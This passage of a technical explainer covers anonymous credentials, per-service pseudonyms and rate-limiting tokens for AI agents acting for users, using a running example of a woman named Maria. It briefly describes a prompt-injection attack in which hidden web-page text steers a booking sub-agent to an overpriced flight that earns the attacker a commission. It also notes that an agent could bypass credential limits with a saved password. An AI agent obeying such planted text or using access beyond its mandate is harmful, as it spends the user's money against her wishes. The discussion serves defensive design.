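The index that Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat add to the context offers a compromise. If the airline allows indexes from 1 to 3, Maria can assign a different one to each agent, and the airline knows that nobody has more than three pseudonyms. Her phone would have to make the proofs or sign the mandates, because an agent that held the secret could compute all three pseudonyms. The maximum also affects how much a ban achieves, because an owner whose agent loses one pseudonym still has two others.

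A limit of one pseudonym per person makes sense for things each person should get only once, such as a free trial. In other cases, allowing each person a few pseudonyms protects owners better and still prevents anyone from posing as a large group.

### Lending proof of personhood

A per-person limit fails if one person can obtain several master secrets. Maria's bank can prevent this among its own customers, but someone with accounts at five banks might get five secrets. A personhood credential is meant to prevent this by proving that its holder is a real person, and in stricter versions that the person has only one such credential, without revealing the holder's identity. South and colleagues suggest combining these credentials with delegation, so that online spaces reserved for humans could admit agents that act for verified people.

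World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, already lets people lend proof of personhood to agents. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to check that each person is unique. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reported that World had verified nearly 18 million people when it launched its AgentKit software in beta in March. The article also lists suspensions and investigations in five countries or territories. Kenya's High Court ruled that World's collection of biometric data there was illegal, and Spain ordered World to delete its iris data.

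According to Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity*, after an Orb scan, a person registers the address of the agent's cryptocurrency wallet in AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain. The agent signs a short-lived message with the wallet's key, and the service checks the signature and looks up the wallet. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, then gives the agent a browser that bot-protection companies recognise.

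The search company Exa uses AgentKit to limit free requests per person. According to Exa's *World AgentKit*, the registry translates each wallet into an anonymous "humanId", and each human gets 100 free requests a month. Two agents with the same owner share that allowance even if they have different wallets, so the humanId is a pseudonym for the person.

The humanId does not appear to differ between services, since the lookup that Exa and AgentLair (2026) describe starts from the wallet and neither mentions the service's name as an input. If the registry gives every service the same humanId for a wallet, the pharmacy and the job board could use it to match Maria's records, and a second wallet would not help her. World's underlying proofs of personhood avoid this problem because their identifier depends on the user, the service and the action, according to docs.rs' *world id primitives*, the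 documentation for one of World's software libraries. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that the April version made these identifiers single-use to prevent matching across sites. World could presumably give agents the same protection, and The Defiant reported that a more advanced AgentKit would follow the new version.

World has since extended the idea to more users. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI* describes a version that lets individuals link agents such as Claude Code or Codex with an API key, a secret string that software sends to identify itself. In October, Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World was offering banks a set of tools that includes agent verification.

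Human backing is much weaker evidence of an agent's authority than a mandate is. The checks Exa describes establish that a verified person registered the wallet and has free requests left, but they don't establish what that person allowed the agent to do. Someone could also register a stranger's agent for money, as straw principals do under real-name systems. A shared allowance limits what the stranger gains, but the service still has the wrong person on record.

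### The same key, a different agent

Maria's mandate names a key, but the program that uses the key can change before the mandate expires. In April, Morrow (2026) raised this issue on a W3C credentials mailing list. A person who receives authority is still the same person when they use it, whereas an AI agent may use it after a model upgrade, in a new session, or after context compaction (software shortening the agent's working record to fit the model's memory).

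Suppose Maria told her agent in conversation to hide her profile from her employer, and compaction drops that instruction. The agent's next application makes the profile visible to everyone. Its key and mandate are still valid, so the job board has no reason to refuse. Restarting an agent from a saved copy can also leave two processes with the same key, each of which buys a €140 ticket. Keeping the key in a secure chip would not prevent this, since the chip would sign for both.

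Morrow suggests attaching a record of the agent's state to the delegation, so that a service can check whether the agent is still within "acceptable behavioral distance" of what the principal authorised. Karp (2026) replies that people change too, after a sleepless night or a quarrel. He thinks the more important difference between agents and people is that someone can shut an agent down and start another, based on a different model, under the same identity. He concludes that a service should place its trust in the person who gave the agent its task.

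Karp's answer is enough for liability, because the airline can hold Maria to her mandate whichever model used it. It helps Maria less, because she may not know that her operator changed the model overnight. Nelson addresses this with an optional measurement of the model's identity and version, its standing instructions and its settings. If the measurement no longer matches, the agent cannot proceed. The user must give approval again if the model's provider updates it, and the protocol always blocks a substitution it classes as malicious.

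This would not detect a changed conversation, only a changed model, because an agent that has just read a malicious web page still has the same model and settings. The measurement can also make the agent linkable. If the standing instructions mention Maria's medicine or her interview, their hash is probably unique, and she would be sending it to every service. To avoid this, the operator could perform the check internally, or the agent could prove in zero knowledge that its configuration is on an approved list.

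Changing the agent's identity after every update would create a different problem. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry*, a draft from April 2026, argues that robots such as delivery vehicles and surgical assistants need identities that persist through software updates and repairs, because an update could otherwise separate a machine from its record of past accidents. Keeping the identifier and making the authority short-lived is better, so that Maria has to renew the mandate after an update. The limits that matter most to her, such as the hidden profile and a total budget of €150, should be in the mandate, where the job board and the airline can enforce them even if the agent loses its record of the conversation.

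Services would also need to check the mandate during long sessions. Browserbase checks an AgentKit proof only when a session begins, and the session then stays verified until it ends.

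## Proving a chain of delegations without naming its members

A mandate from Maria's phone works only at a service she has named. A delegatable anonymous credential, which its holder can pass on in restricted form, would let the sub-agent book with any airline that trusts Maria's bank.

### Issue, delegate, show

An issuer issues the first credential, holders delegate it, and the last holder shows it to a service. For Maria's flight, the chain could look like this:

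| Operation | From | To | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | The bank | Maria | Book flights, trains and hotels for up to €1,000 |
| Delegate | Maria | Her agent | Book flights and trains for up to €400 |
| Delegate | Her agent | The sub-agent | Book flights for up to €150 |
| Show | The sub-agent | The airline | Book this flight for €140 |

Maria sets the agent's limit above her flight budget so that the agent can also book a train from the airport. The chain has a depth of two because holders delegated the credential twice after the bank issued it.

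Each row narrows the one before, as the rule of attenuation requires. With the access tokens that most software uses today, a service often has to trust the issuer to enforce this rule. In an internet draft from August, *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) proposes that a service should be able to check compliance itself, using only what the agent presents.

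The usual way to check narrowing is to treat authority as a set of permissions and require each set to be a subset of the one before. This works only if the sets contain no prohibitions. Suppose Maria's instruction to hide her profile from her employer were one item in her agent's set. A sub-agent's set without that item would still be a subset, so it would pass the check even though it had lost a restriction. Maria would have to restate the instruction as a permission, such as "may file hidden applications".

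A scheme is unforgeable if dishonest holders who pool all their credentials still can't show a permission that none of them received, or produce a valid chain containing a delegation falsely attributed to an honest holder. No scheme can control what dishonest holders do among themselves, since they can always share their keys.

Anonymity means hiding the chain from both the service and the next delegate. If two chains both permit a request, the service shouldn't be able to tell which of them a showing came from. The next delegate, in this case the sub-agent, may belong to a company Maria has never heard of. A scheme can hide the chain from the airline and still reveal all of it to the sub-agent.

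The airline learns that somebody with authority from the bank may book this flight at this price. In many schemes it also learns how many delegations the chain contains. Maria is better off if the sub-agent can prove that €140 is within its spending limit without revealing the limit, because an airline that knew the limit could raise the fare to €149.

### How the constructions developed

With ordinary signatures, the sub-agent would have to show the airline the bank's signature on Maria's key, Maria's signature on the agent's key and the agent's signature on the sub-agent's key. The sub-agent can hide these from the airline with one zero-knowledge proof, but hiding them from the sub-agent as well is harder, because it then has to prove something about signatures it has never seen.

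Chase and Lysyanskaya gave the first solution in *On Signatures of Knowledge* (2006). In their example, a Brown University employee uses her anonymous credential to issue a pass to a visitor, who uses that pass to issue another to a taxi driver. The driver knows the chain's length and that it starts at the university, but not who is in it. A signature of knowledge shows that somebody who knows a certain secret signed a message. The secret can itself be a signature of knowledge, so each pass can serve as the key for issuing the next.

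Each proof therefore has to show that the proof before it is valid, so the length grows exponentially with the number of delegations. If every proof were a hundred times as long as the one inside it, three delegations would multiply the length by a million. Chase and Lysyanskaya considered their system too inefficient for practical use.

*Randomizable Proofs and Delegatable Anonymous Credentials* (Belenkiy, Camenisch and colleagues, 2009) reduced this to growth in proportion to the depth. A delegator gives the recipient a commitment to the recipient's own secret key and a proof that the delegator signed the committed key, but never the signature itself. The recipient can then alter both so that nobody recognises them. In the toy commitment 2ᵃ × 3ʳ mod 23, the values *a* = 4 and *r* = 2 gave 6. Multiplying by 3 gives 18, which still contains the 4 but now with *r* = 3. Belenkiy and colleagues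 found that someone can adjust an existing kind of proof, due to Groth and Sahai, to fit the new commitment without knowing the signature inside the proof. A holder delegates by adding one more proof to the list and disguising the earlier ones.

Each signature includes a label computed from the issuer's public key and the position in the chain, which stops holders from combining pieces of different chains. A second attack exploited a symmetry in the initial signature scheme, where a signature by key *k* on message *m* is *g* raised to the power 1/(*k* + *m*). In a chain, the message is the next member's secret key. If a dishonest delegator with key 3 signed Maria's key, 4, the result would be *g* to the power 1/7, which is also Maria's signature on 3. He could then present it as proof that Maria had delegated to him. The final scheme removes the symmetry by putting freshly chosen keys between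 the two members' keys.

These proofs were still slow and long. In *Practical UC-Secure Delegatable Credentials with Attributes and Their Application to Blockchain* (2017), Camenisch, Drijvers and Dubovitskaya made them practical by giving up privacy between members of the chain. They argued that a delegator and a delegate usually know each other, particularly where head offices authorise branches. Each delegate receives the whole chain, including every signature, public key and attribute, and hides it only from the service. Without attributes, each level adds 4 group elements to a showing, compared with 90 in the 2009 scheme. On a laptop, a showing with four hidden attributes took 50 milliseconds to make and 40 to check.

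This suits a company that delegates to its own departments, but not Maria, whose sub-agent would receive her public key and everything the bank had signed about her, including her name if that was an attribute. The scheme also lets each delegator sign any attributes it likes. Maria's agent could give the sub-agent a limit of €1,000 even though its own limit was €400, so the airline would need proof of the limit at every level and would have to apply the lowest.

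Mercurial signatures, which Crites and Lysyanskaya introduced in 2019, hide the members from both the service and the next delegate without long proofs. A holder can disguise the public keys in the chain and adapt the signatures to match. But a delegator can still recognize its own key. Suppose the agent's secret key is the pair 2 and 3, and its public key is 4² = 16 and 4³ = 18, modulo 23. To disguise this key, the sub-agent raises both numbers to a random power, 5, and gets 6 and 3. The agent can use its secret key to work out that 6 is 12² and 3 is 12³. It gets 12 both times, which almost never happens with someone else's key when the numbers are large.

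*Delegatable Anonymous Credentials From Mercurial Signatures With Stronger Privacy* (Griffy, Lysyanskaya and colleagues, 2024) repaired this by using a different base for each part of the key. With bases 4 and 2, removing the secret powers leaves 4⁵ = 12 and 2⁵ = 9. To recognise its key, the agent would have to tell that these are the same power of two different bases. The difficulty of this problem also protects per-service pseudonyms. Anyone who knew how the bases were related could still recognise their key, so many participants can generate the bases in turn. Nobody knows the relation as long as at least one of them discards their contribution. About 95,000 people took part in a similar procedure for the Ethereum blockchain.

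Mir and colleagues proposed a different scheme in 2023, in which a credential contains one signature on a list of commitments. Each delegator adds a commitment to a set of attributes and updates the signature. For example, if flights, trains and hotels are numbered 2, 3 and 5, and a hidden number is 7, the commitment is (7 − 2) × (7 − 3) × (7 − 5) = 40. To prove that the set includes flights and trains, the holder supplies the remaining factor, 2, and the service checks that 2 × 5 × 4 = 40. To falsely claim permission number 4, a holder would have to compute 40 ÷ (7 − 4), which they can't do without knowing the 7. In the real scheme, curve points hide all of these values, and random numbers disguise the points at each showing.

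A delegator can stop later holders from showing an earlier level's attributes by withholding the random number that opens the commitment. It can also add attributes of its own, so a service has to know which party to trust for each attribute. For example, an airline that accepts spending limits only from the bank should ignore "may spend €1,000" if an agent added it at its own level.

All of these schemes hide the members' identities from the airline. They differ in what they reveal to the sub-agent and in the resources a showing requires.

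| Scheme | What the sub-agent learns about earlier members | How a showing grows | Main drawback for Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase and Lysyanskaya (2006) | How many there are | Exponentially with depth | Impractical |
| Belenkiy and colleagues (2009) | How many, and the attributes each one added | In proportion to depth | Slow, and every showing reveals all the attributes |
| Camenisch and colleagues (2017) | Their public keys and all their attributes | In proportion to depth | No privacy from the sub-agent |
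| Mercurial signatures (2019) | How many there are | In proportion to depth | Her agent can recognise the sub-agent's showings |
| Mir and colleagues (2023) | How many there are | By one commitment per level | The bank and one delegator together can break anonymity |
| Griffy and colleagues (2024) | How many there are | In proportion to depth | Privacy depends on an honest participant in the setup |

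### One proof in place of the chain

In every scheme in the table, the last holder keeps data that grows with each delegation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues object to this in *PCC* (November 2026) because it makes showings less efficient and reveals the depth of the chain to the holder. In their example, a manager arranges loans with authority that has passed through several intermediaries. A manager who learned how many intermediaries there were, or who they were, could look for a shorter route and keep more of the fees. An operator of flight-search agents might likewise try to bypass a platform that sends it customers.

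Their proposal, Proof-Carrying Credentials, replaces the chain with a single proof that each delegator updates. When Maria's agent delegates to the sub-agent, it does the following:

1. It makes a commitment to the sub-agent's public key and permissions. It already has a similar commitment to its own key and permissions, which it received from Maria.
2. It signs a message that contains both commitments and the new permissions.
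3. It makes a zero-knowledge proof that the proof it received from Maria is valid, that it knows what both commitments contain, that the new permissions are a subset of the old ones, and that the signature matches the key in its own commitment.
4. It gives the sub-agent the new commitment, the values needed to open it, and the new proof.

The sub-agent never receives Maria's commitment or any of the signatures. To book a flight, it updates the proof again, showing that it knows the secret key for its commitment and that the order is within its permissions. The final proof also covers the order and a random number from the airline. The airline checks this proof with the bank's public key.

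The 2006 construction also put proofs inside proofs, but the newer proof system, a form of incrementally verifiable computation, produces proofs of a fixed size that take a fixed amount of work to check. Checking the previous proof therefore adds the same amount of work to each step, no matter how many steps came before.

The agent computes the sub-agent's credential, but it can't recognise the sub-agent's showings, because the airline never receives the commitment inside the credential. The sub-agent may know that the agent delegated to it, but it can't work out from its credential whether the agent got its authority directly from the bank or through ten others. No credential can prevent the agent from telling the sub-agent this.

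Narrowing happens inside the proof, so an agent with a limit of €400 can't produce a valid credential for €1,000. The subset rule needs a small adjustment for amounts. An agent with a €400 limit could hold two permissions, "up to €150" and "up to €400", and pass on only the first to give the next agent a €150 limit.

### What the tests measured

Wang and colleagues tested two versions at depths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a desktop computer with an AMD Ryzen 7 processor. The conventional version uses the Halo2 proof system. The other uses Plonky2, which relies on hash functions instead of the elliptic curves that quantum computers could break.

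| Measurement | Conventional version | Post-quantum version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the final proof | 7.344 KB | 157.9 KB |
| Time to check it | About 36 ms | 3.8 ms |
| Time for each delegation | 4.4 to 4.8 s | 1.03 s |

The proof size was the same at every depth, and the times hardly varied. In the conventional version, the proof also stayed at 7.344 KB when the service asked for proof of something more complicated, such as that a number lies in a range or a value is on a list. The post-quantum proof is about 21 times larger but nearly ten times faster to check.

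The table leaves out the time the sub-agent needs to make a showing, which matters more to Maria than the time to delegate. In a separate experiment with a hash-based version, using 16 processor threads, a showing took about 0.95 seconds with one group of settings and 1.8 to 1.9 seconds with a more demanding one. Showings for thirty fare enquiries would therefore take about half a minute to a minute, which is one more reason for the sub-agent to search without proofs.

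The same experiment compared the single proof with two versions that kept the explicit chain. One always allowed for 16 delegations, which hides the true depth from the service. With the lighter settings, the single proof took 51 to 58 percent less time than this version, and with the demanding ones 13 to 24 percent less, but it used more than twice the memory. The other version checked only the delegations that had taken place. With the demanding settings, it was faster than the single proof at depths of 0, 1 and 2. Maria's chain has a depth of two, so with those settings the single proof would give her privacy from the sub-agent but would be slower.

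The security claims assume that the bank is honest, since anyone with its signing key can start a chain with any permissions. The proofs of unforgeability and anonymity also assume that the underlying proof system has stronger properties than soundness, which means that nobody can prove a false statement. In particular, it must be possible in principle to recover the entire chain from any valid proof that an attacker produces. Nobody has shown that the tested software has these properties. Wang and colleagues also say that the post-quantum version's 128-bit security level is a nominal target, which their analysis does not establish.

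The post-quantum version signs with keys that are each safe to use only once, so the software has to keep track of which ones it has used. If an operator restored Maria's agent from a saved copy, the copy might sign a second delegation with a key the agent had already used, and someone who saw both signatures might then be able to forge a third. The published tests didn't cover networks, revocation, the overhead of running the system among many parties, or side channels such as timing that might reveal the chain's depth. These gaps are normal for a month-old design, but an airline shouldn't yet rely on it for real bookings.

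### Whether a hidden chain is auditable

Suppose the sub-agent books a flight for €400 and the airline has a valid proof on file. The proof shows that a permitted chain of delegations runs from the bank to whoever made the booking, and that each delegation stayed within the limits of the one before, but it doesn't show who made the mistake.

The agent may have passed on its whole €400 limit when it should have reduced it to €150. The subset rule allows this because a set is a subset of itself. Or the agent may have passed on the whole limit to leave room for a later flight, and told the sub-agent in an ordinary message to stay below €150 unless everything else was full. In that case, the sub-agent ignored or misread the message. Maria may also have told her agent that €400 was acceptable and then changed her mind. The airline would hold the same kind of proof in all three cases.

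The airline can still use the proof to show that it accepted only what the chain allowed. The proof also rules out the possibility that the agent signed a €150 limit and the sub-agent broke it, because the sub-agent could not then have made a valid proof for €400. A hidden chain is auditable in the sense that anyone can check whether the action was within the delegated authority. But Reece also wants investigators to be able to use records from different organisations to reconstruct, after an incident, who authorised the action, through which intermediaries and for which principal.

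Proof-Carrying Credentials leave the last holder without those records by design. The sub-agent can open its own commitment to show that its limit was €400, which clears it of exceeding its signed authority. But it can't prove who gave it that limit, because it has no signature from the agent. The agent can keep a copy of its signature, or delete it if the signature would be damaging.

Receipts would fix this without exposing the chain. Each delegator would give the next holder a signed statement of the permissions it passed on and any accompanying instructions. The sub-agent would hold a receipt from the agent, which it already knows, and the agent would hold one from Maria. Neither the sub-agent nor the airline would see the whole chain, but an investigator who collected both receipts could compare the €150 in Maria's instruction with the €400 in the agent's. This works only if the holders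 keep their receipts and the investigator can find out whom to ask.

The showing doesn't help with that, because it contains neither the holder's key nor a pseudonym. The airline couldn't even tell that the same sub-agent had booked twice. Putting an identifier for Maria among the permissions wouldn't solve the problem, since the subset rule would let any delegator drop it. Reece requires that intermediaries be unable to alter the principal's identity. A designer could meet this requirement by adding a hidden field that every delegation must copy unchanged. A tracing authority could later use the field to identify the principal, or a per-service pseudonym could be derived from it. This would change the published design and require its own security proof.

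Hiding the members also makes it harder to exclude one of them. Griffy and colleagues point out that a credential from the scheme by Mir and colleagues contains no trace of earlier delegators, so a service can't easily refuse credentials that passed through a delegator it no longer trusts.

### Revealing depth, roles or rules

A chain can reveal something about its members without naming them. The table shows what the airline would gain from each kind of disclosure and what Maria could lose.

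| What the sub-agent reveals | What the airline gains | What it could cost Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | It can refuse long chains | An unusual depth makes her bookings easier to recognise |
| Roles, such as "personal agent" and "flight-search agent" | It can set different rules for different kinds of agent | A role that only one company has is as good as a name |
| Rules, such as "flights only, up to €150" | It can check the order against them | It learns how much she would pay, and an odd combination may identify her |
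| Names | It can contact each member directly | It can link the booking to all their other activity |

The chain's depth gives away the least, but it's also weak evidence of risk, because a chain of two careless agents can do more harm than a chain of six careful ones. An airline may instead want assurance that the chain contains no more delegations than Maria allowed. A proof can provide this without revealing the depth if the permissions include a counter that must fall by one at each delegation. The scheme by Mir and colleagues already lets a delegator limit further levels of delegation, although a service can still see how many there have been.

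Roles are more useful in a dispute. In the scheme by Belenkiy and colleagues, a forum user can prove that the "webmaster of Crypto Forum" made him its "moderator" without revealing who either of them is. If he deletes the wrong messages, the proof at least shows that a webmaster appointed him. But if the forum has only one webmaster, the role identifies that person. Mir and colleagues describe a similar problem with mobile driving licences, where the name of the issuing office can reveal roughly where the holder lives. If a separate office handles asylum seekers, its name also reveals their status.

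Rules are the best thing to prove, because the airline needs them to decide. Proving that this order complies with the rules is even safer for the sub-agent than revealing them, because the airline then learns that €140 is acceptable but not whether €149 would be.

### Checking a number and checking an intention

"No more than €400" is easy to check because the fare and the limit are both numbers. The usual proof subtracts the fare from the limit and shows that the difference fits into a fixed number of binary digits. A fare of €390 leaves 10, which is 000001010 in nine digits. A fare of €410 leaves −10. Proof systems count modulo a very large number, so −10 becomes a value too large for nine digits, and the proof fails. The airline can run this check without knowing the limit, and everyone who repeats it gets the same answer.

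Even so, the parties have to agree what the number means. A €390 fare with a €30 charge for a cabin bag is within the limit only if the bag charge doesn't count as part of the price. Reece deals with this in rules for actions that need a person's approval at the last moment. The parties must declare how the fields of the approval correspond to those of the order, and a service must refuse if the correspondence is incomplete or ambiguous. For Maria, the credential could specify the total in euros, including all compulsory charges and one cabin bag.

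A limit on each booking does not limit the total. Because the showings are unlinkable, three airlines could each accept a valid proof from the same sub-agent for a €390 booking.

Maria's actual wish is harder to check. She wants a flight that gets her to the interview in good time, with her medicine still cold, at a reasonable price. Some of this can be written as fields in a credential. "Lands before ten on Tuesday" is a comparison of two times, and "the airline allows refrigerated medicine in the cabin" can be a list of approved airlines. But a flight that lands at 9.50 passes the first check and can still make her miss the interview. No formula settles what "in good time" means, since it depends on the queue at passport control and how far the office is from the airport. A language model could judge it, and a proof could in principle show that a particular model had approved the booking,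 but not that its judgement was correct.

An attacker who takes over the sub-agent can exploit this gap. Hidden text on a web page might cause it to choose the most expensive flight under the limit, on an airline that pays the attacker a commission. The order would satisfy every rule in the credential. Reece accepts that limits on authority can't prevent this kind of misuse, and puts the correctness of an agent's reasoning outside the draft's scope. Tight limits do reduce the damage. If the credential allows €150, the attacker can at worst make the sub-agent buy a bad flight for that amount.

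The limits also have no effect on actions that bypass the credential. If Maria's agent still had her saved airline password, it could log in as her and buy a €900 ticket, and the airline would not ask for a proof of delegation. The chain can control what her agents spend only if they have no other way to pay or log in and the airline refuses bookings from agents without a proof.

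## Limiting and blocking an agent without identifying its user

Suppose the agent that reserves forty seats and lets them all lapse works for a ticket reseller. Its credential is valid, and each hold is within its permissions. It runs on the same operator's servers as Maria's agent. The airline could block the network address the requests come from, but this would also shut out Maria and the operator's other customers.

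Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains why agents make it harder for websites to tell malicious users from honest ones. Websites distinguish visitors by their IP addresses and by details of their browsers and devices, but agents on one platform share a small range of addresses and run the same software on the same hardware. Web Bot Auth lets a platform identify itself to a site, but doesn't show which of the platform's customers is behind a request. Cloudflare opposes extending it to individual users because of the risk to their privacy. Sites instead need a way to count one user's requests, and to block that user, without learning who the user is or being able to link the requests.

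### One token per request

Privacy Pass, a 2018 protocol, gives each user a limited number of tokens, and a service accepts each token only once. According to Mozilla (2026), its original purpose was to spare users of the Tor anonymity network from Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs.

The tokens rely on the blind signatures that Chaum invented for electronic money. Someone has to limit how many tokens each user gets. The operator of a hosted agent can do this, since its customers already log in. An issuer can stop trusting an operator that lets its customers have too many tokens.

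With the toy signature keys used earlier (private power 7, public power 3, divisor 33), Maria's agent gets and spends a token as follows:

1. The operator confirms that Maria has some of her hourly allowance left.
2. The agent picks a random number, 8, called the nullifier. It blinds this with another random number, 2, and sends the issuer 2³ × 8 mod 33 = 31.
3. The issuer signs the 31 and returns 31⁷ mod 33 = 4. The agent divides by 2 to get 2, which is the signature on 8. The token is the pair 8 and 2.
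4. The agent sends the token to the airline with a fare enquiry. The airline checks that 2³ = 8 and that 8 is not on its list of used nullifiers. It then adds 8 to the list and answers the enquiry.

Even if the operator, the issuer and the airline compare their records, the token itself doesn't reveal which user received it.

With keys of realistic size, steps 2 and 3 each send 256 bytes. Issuing a token therefore requires sending about 0.5 KB, and a thousand requests require about 500 KB. Cloudflare considers this manageable but would prefer the amount of data to grow more slowly than the number of requests.

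The tokens also can't enforce a separate limit at each site. If Maria's agent used the same token at the airline and the job board, the two sites could link her visits, so it needs a new token for every request at every site. One allowance then has to cover all her errands, while the reseller can use an entire allowance on one airline. No one can cancel just one user's tokens after issuing them. The airline can refuse a bad request, but the reseller's remaining tokens stay valid until the issuer changes its key, which would also cancel Maria's.

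### A separate limit at each site

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) replace the batch of tokens with one credential. The holder can show it up to N times at each site, and nobody can link the showings to one another or to the credential's issuance. An agent can also show it many times at once, which suits a sub-agent that sends thirty fare enquiries in parallel.

Each showing includes a tag computed from the credential's secret, the site's name and a counter. If the limit is 100, the counter can be anything from 0 to 99. In a toy version modulo 23, suppose the secret is 5 and the airline's name hashes to 9, as it did for pseudonyms. The tag is 9 raised to the power 1/(5 + counter). Powers of 9 repeat after eleven steps, so exponents are taken modulo 11, where 1/5 is 9 and 1/6 is 2. The tag for counter 0 is 9⁹ mod 23 = 2, and the tag for counter 1 is 9² mod 23 = 12. The agent proves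 that it used the secret in its credential and a permitted counter.

After a hundred enquiries, the agent has used every counter. If it tries a 101st with counter 100, the airline rejects the enquiry because the counter is out of range. If it reuses counter 0, it produces tag 2 again, and the airline finds that tag on its list. The airline learns that the same holder made both attempts, but not who the holder is or which other 99 enquiries the agent made. At the job board, whose name hashes to a different number, the agent still has a hundred showings left.

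A quantum computer would break this privacy. *Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) contrasts ARC with ordinary Privacy Pass tokens, which a quantum attacker could forge but never link to the user who received them. In the toy example, the attacker could recover 5 and 6, the sums of the secret and the counter, from the tags 2 and 12, and the same sums from the job board's tags. With a realistic secret, only one holder's sums would fall in such a narrow range, so an attacker with old records could link all of her showings. ARC's tags have this weakness for the same reason as per-service pseudonyms, because a value that must repeat can't contain fresh randomness.

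According to the IETF's history of *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, the Privacy Pass working group adopted the proposal in October 2025, subject to cryptographic review. The group stopped work on it on 22 July 2026 because it had found no attractive version that stayed unlinkable against quantum computers. The draft, Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), expired in September.

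### A balance that the service cannot see

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card. Each credential contains a number of credits and a nullifier (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026). For example, the airline could give Maria's agent 100 credits and deduct one for each fare enquiry.

1. The agent reveals the nullifier and proves that its credential contains at least one credit.
2. The airline checks that it has not seen the nullifier before, and records it.
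3. The airline signs a new credential with one credit fewer and a new nullifier. It can subtract the credit without seeing the balance or the new nullifier.

After a hundred enquiries the balance is zero. For a 101st, the agent would have to prove that a balance of −1 is not negative, which fails in the same way as the proof that a €410 fare is below €400. If it reused an earlier credential, the airline would recognise the nullifier. Either way, the airline would not learn whose credits had run out. The unlinkability doesn't depend on any computational problem being hard, because every new credential contains fresh randomness, so the flaw that ended work on ARC does not affect it.

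The agent must receive the new credential before it can spend again. Schlesinger and Meunier (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, treat this as an advantage because only the first copy of a credential to reach the service works, so a thief and the owner cannot both use it. The wait also slows down an abusive agent. If each exchange takes a tenth of a second, one credential allows at most ten requests a second. Maria's sub-agent would need about three seconds for its thirty enquiries, unless the airline let it send them together and spend 30 credits at once.

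The airline can also discourage particular abuses by varying how many credits it deducts for each action. If holding a seat uses ten credits, an agent with 100 credits could hold at most ten seats. In a scheme that Cloudflare sketches, a service deducts few or no credits for ordinary requests and more for suspicious ones, and it issues no new credential when it is confident it is under attack. An attack may become apparent only over many requests. Because the balance reflects past behaviour, the service can act on that behaviour without being able to link the requests.

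A dropped connection can do the same damage as a refusal, because the agent has already spent its old credential and never receives the new one. Schlesinger and Meunier allow the service to store the reply and deliver it later. If the service has deleted the reply, the agent needs to apply for a new credential, so an operator should plan for some honest users to lose their remaining balance.

The table compares the resources needed for a thousand requests, calculated from Cloudflare's measurements. VOPRF tokens are single-use Privacy Pass tokens that use a secret-key function instead of RSA signatures.

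| Method | Data sent to issue | Data sent to use | Computing time for issuer and service |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA tokens | 512 KB | 300 KB | 2.7 seconds |
| VOPRF tokens | 64 KB | 96 KB | 0.16 seconds |
| ARC | 0.7 KB | 288 KB | 0.74 seconds |
| ACT | 0.3 KB | 2,008 KB | 1.8 seconds |

Issuing ARC and ACT credentials adds almost no overhead, but ACT requires more data to be sent overall than the RSA tokens it is meant to improve on, mainly because each use includes a proof about the balance. A service that only wants to cap requests can do so with less overhead by using VOPRF tokens. ACT's extra overhead is justified where the service wants to vary its charges or stop an agent before its allowance runs out.

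### Who can check a credential

Anyone can check an RSA token with the issuer's public key, but checking ARC, ACT or a VOPRF token requires the issuer's private key. Tessaro notes that ACT uses the variant of BBS that works without pairings.

Anyone who has that key can also create credentials. If Maria's bank issued ACT credits for use at the airline, it would have to give the airline a key that would let the airline issue credits in the bank's name. Schlesinger and Meunier therefore limit ACT to cases where one organisation both issues and accepts the credits. Cloudflare could issue them for all the websites behind its network, but not for other sites. It says that versions anyone can check are possible but less efficient, perhaps using pairings as BBS does.

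The airline can issue its own credits if it can stop one person from collecting them repeatedly. Maria's agent could show her bank credential once a day under her per-service pseudonym and receive 100 credits. The airline would know that this pseudonym had collected credits, but it could not link the pseudonym to the enquiries the agent used them for, unless the agent used them very soon after collecting them.

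Credits issued by one airline don't limit what a sub-agent spends across several airlines. To cap total spending at €150, the bank could issue 150 credits, and each airline could forward payments to the bank for checking. The bank would see which airline was paid and how much, but not whose credits were used. The ACT drafts don't describe this arrangement.

### What is in use

Only the older tokens are widely used. According to Mozilla, Apple uses Privacy Pass for its private cloud computing and its web relay, Chrome uses it for hiding IP addresses, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private searches. In each case, a few organisations agreed beforehand who would issue tokens and who would accept them.

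ACT is still experimental. Cloudflare built a demonstration in which an agent receives three credits through the Model Context Protocol and spends them to read a pizza menu. Schlesinger said in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, a slide deck for the IETF's 124th meeting, that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT for limiting AI agents, and that Chrome and Firefox were exploring similar technology for the web. The two ACT drafts from February 2026 were individual proposals due to expire on 17 August.

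### Stopping one offender

A rate limit restrains the reseller, but the airline may want to exclude the agent altogether. Suppose it sends fifty requests a second.

If the airline requires a per-service pseudonym for holding a seat, it can put the reseller's pseudonym on a blocklist and refuse the next request. It doesn't need help from the bank or the operator, and nobody else loses access. The block covers every agent that acts under the same pseudonym. If someone hijacked Maria's sub-agent while it was using her pseudonym, a block would lock her out too, though she could appeal under that pseudonym without giving her name. The airline can't use this method against fare enquiries that carry no pseudonym.

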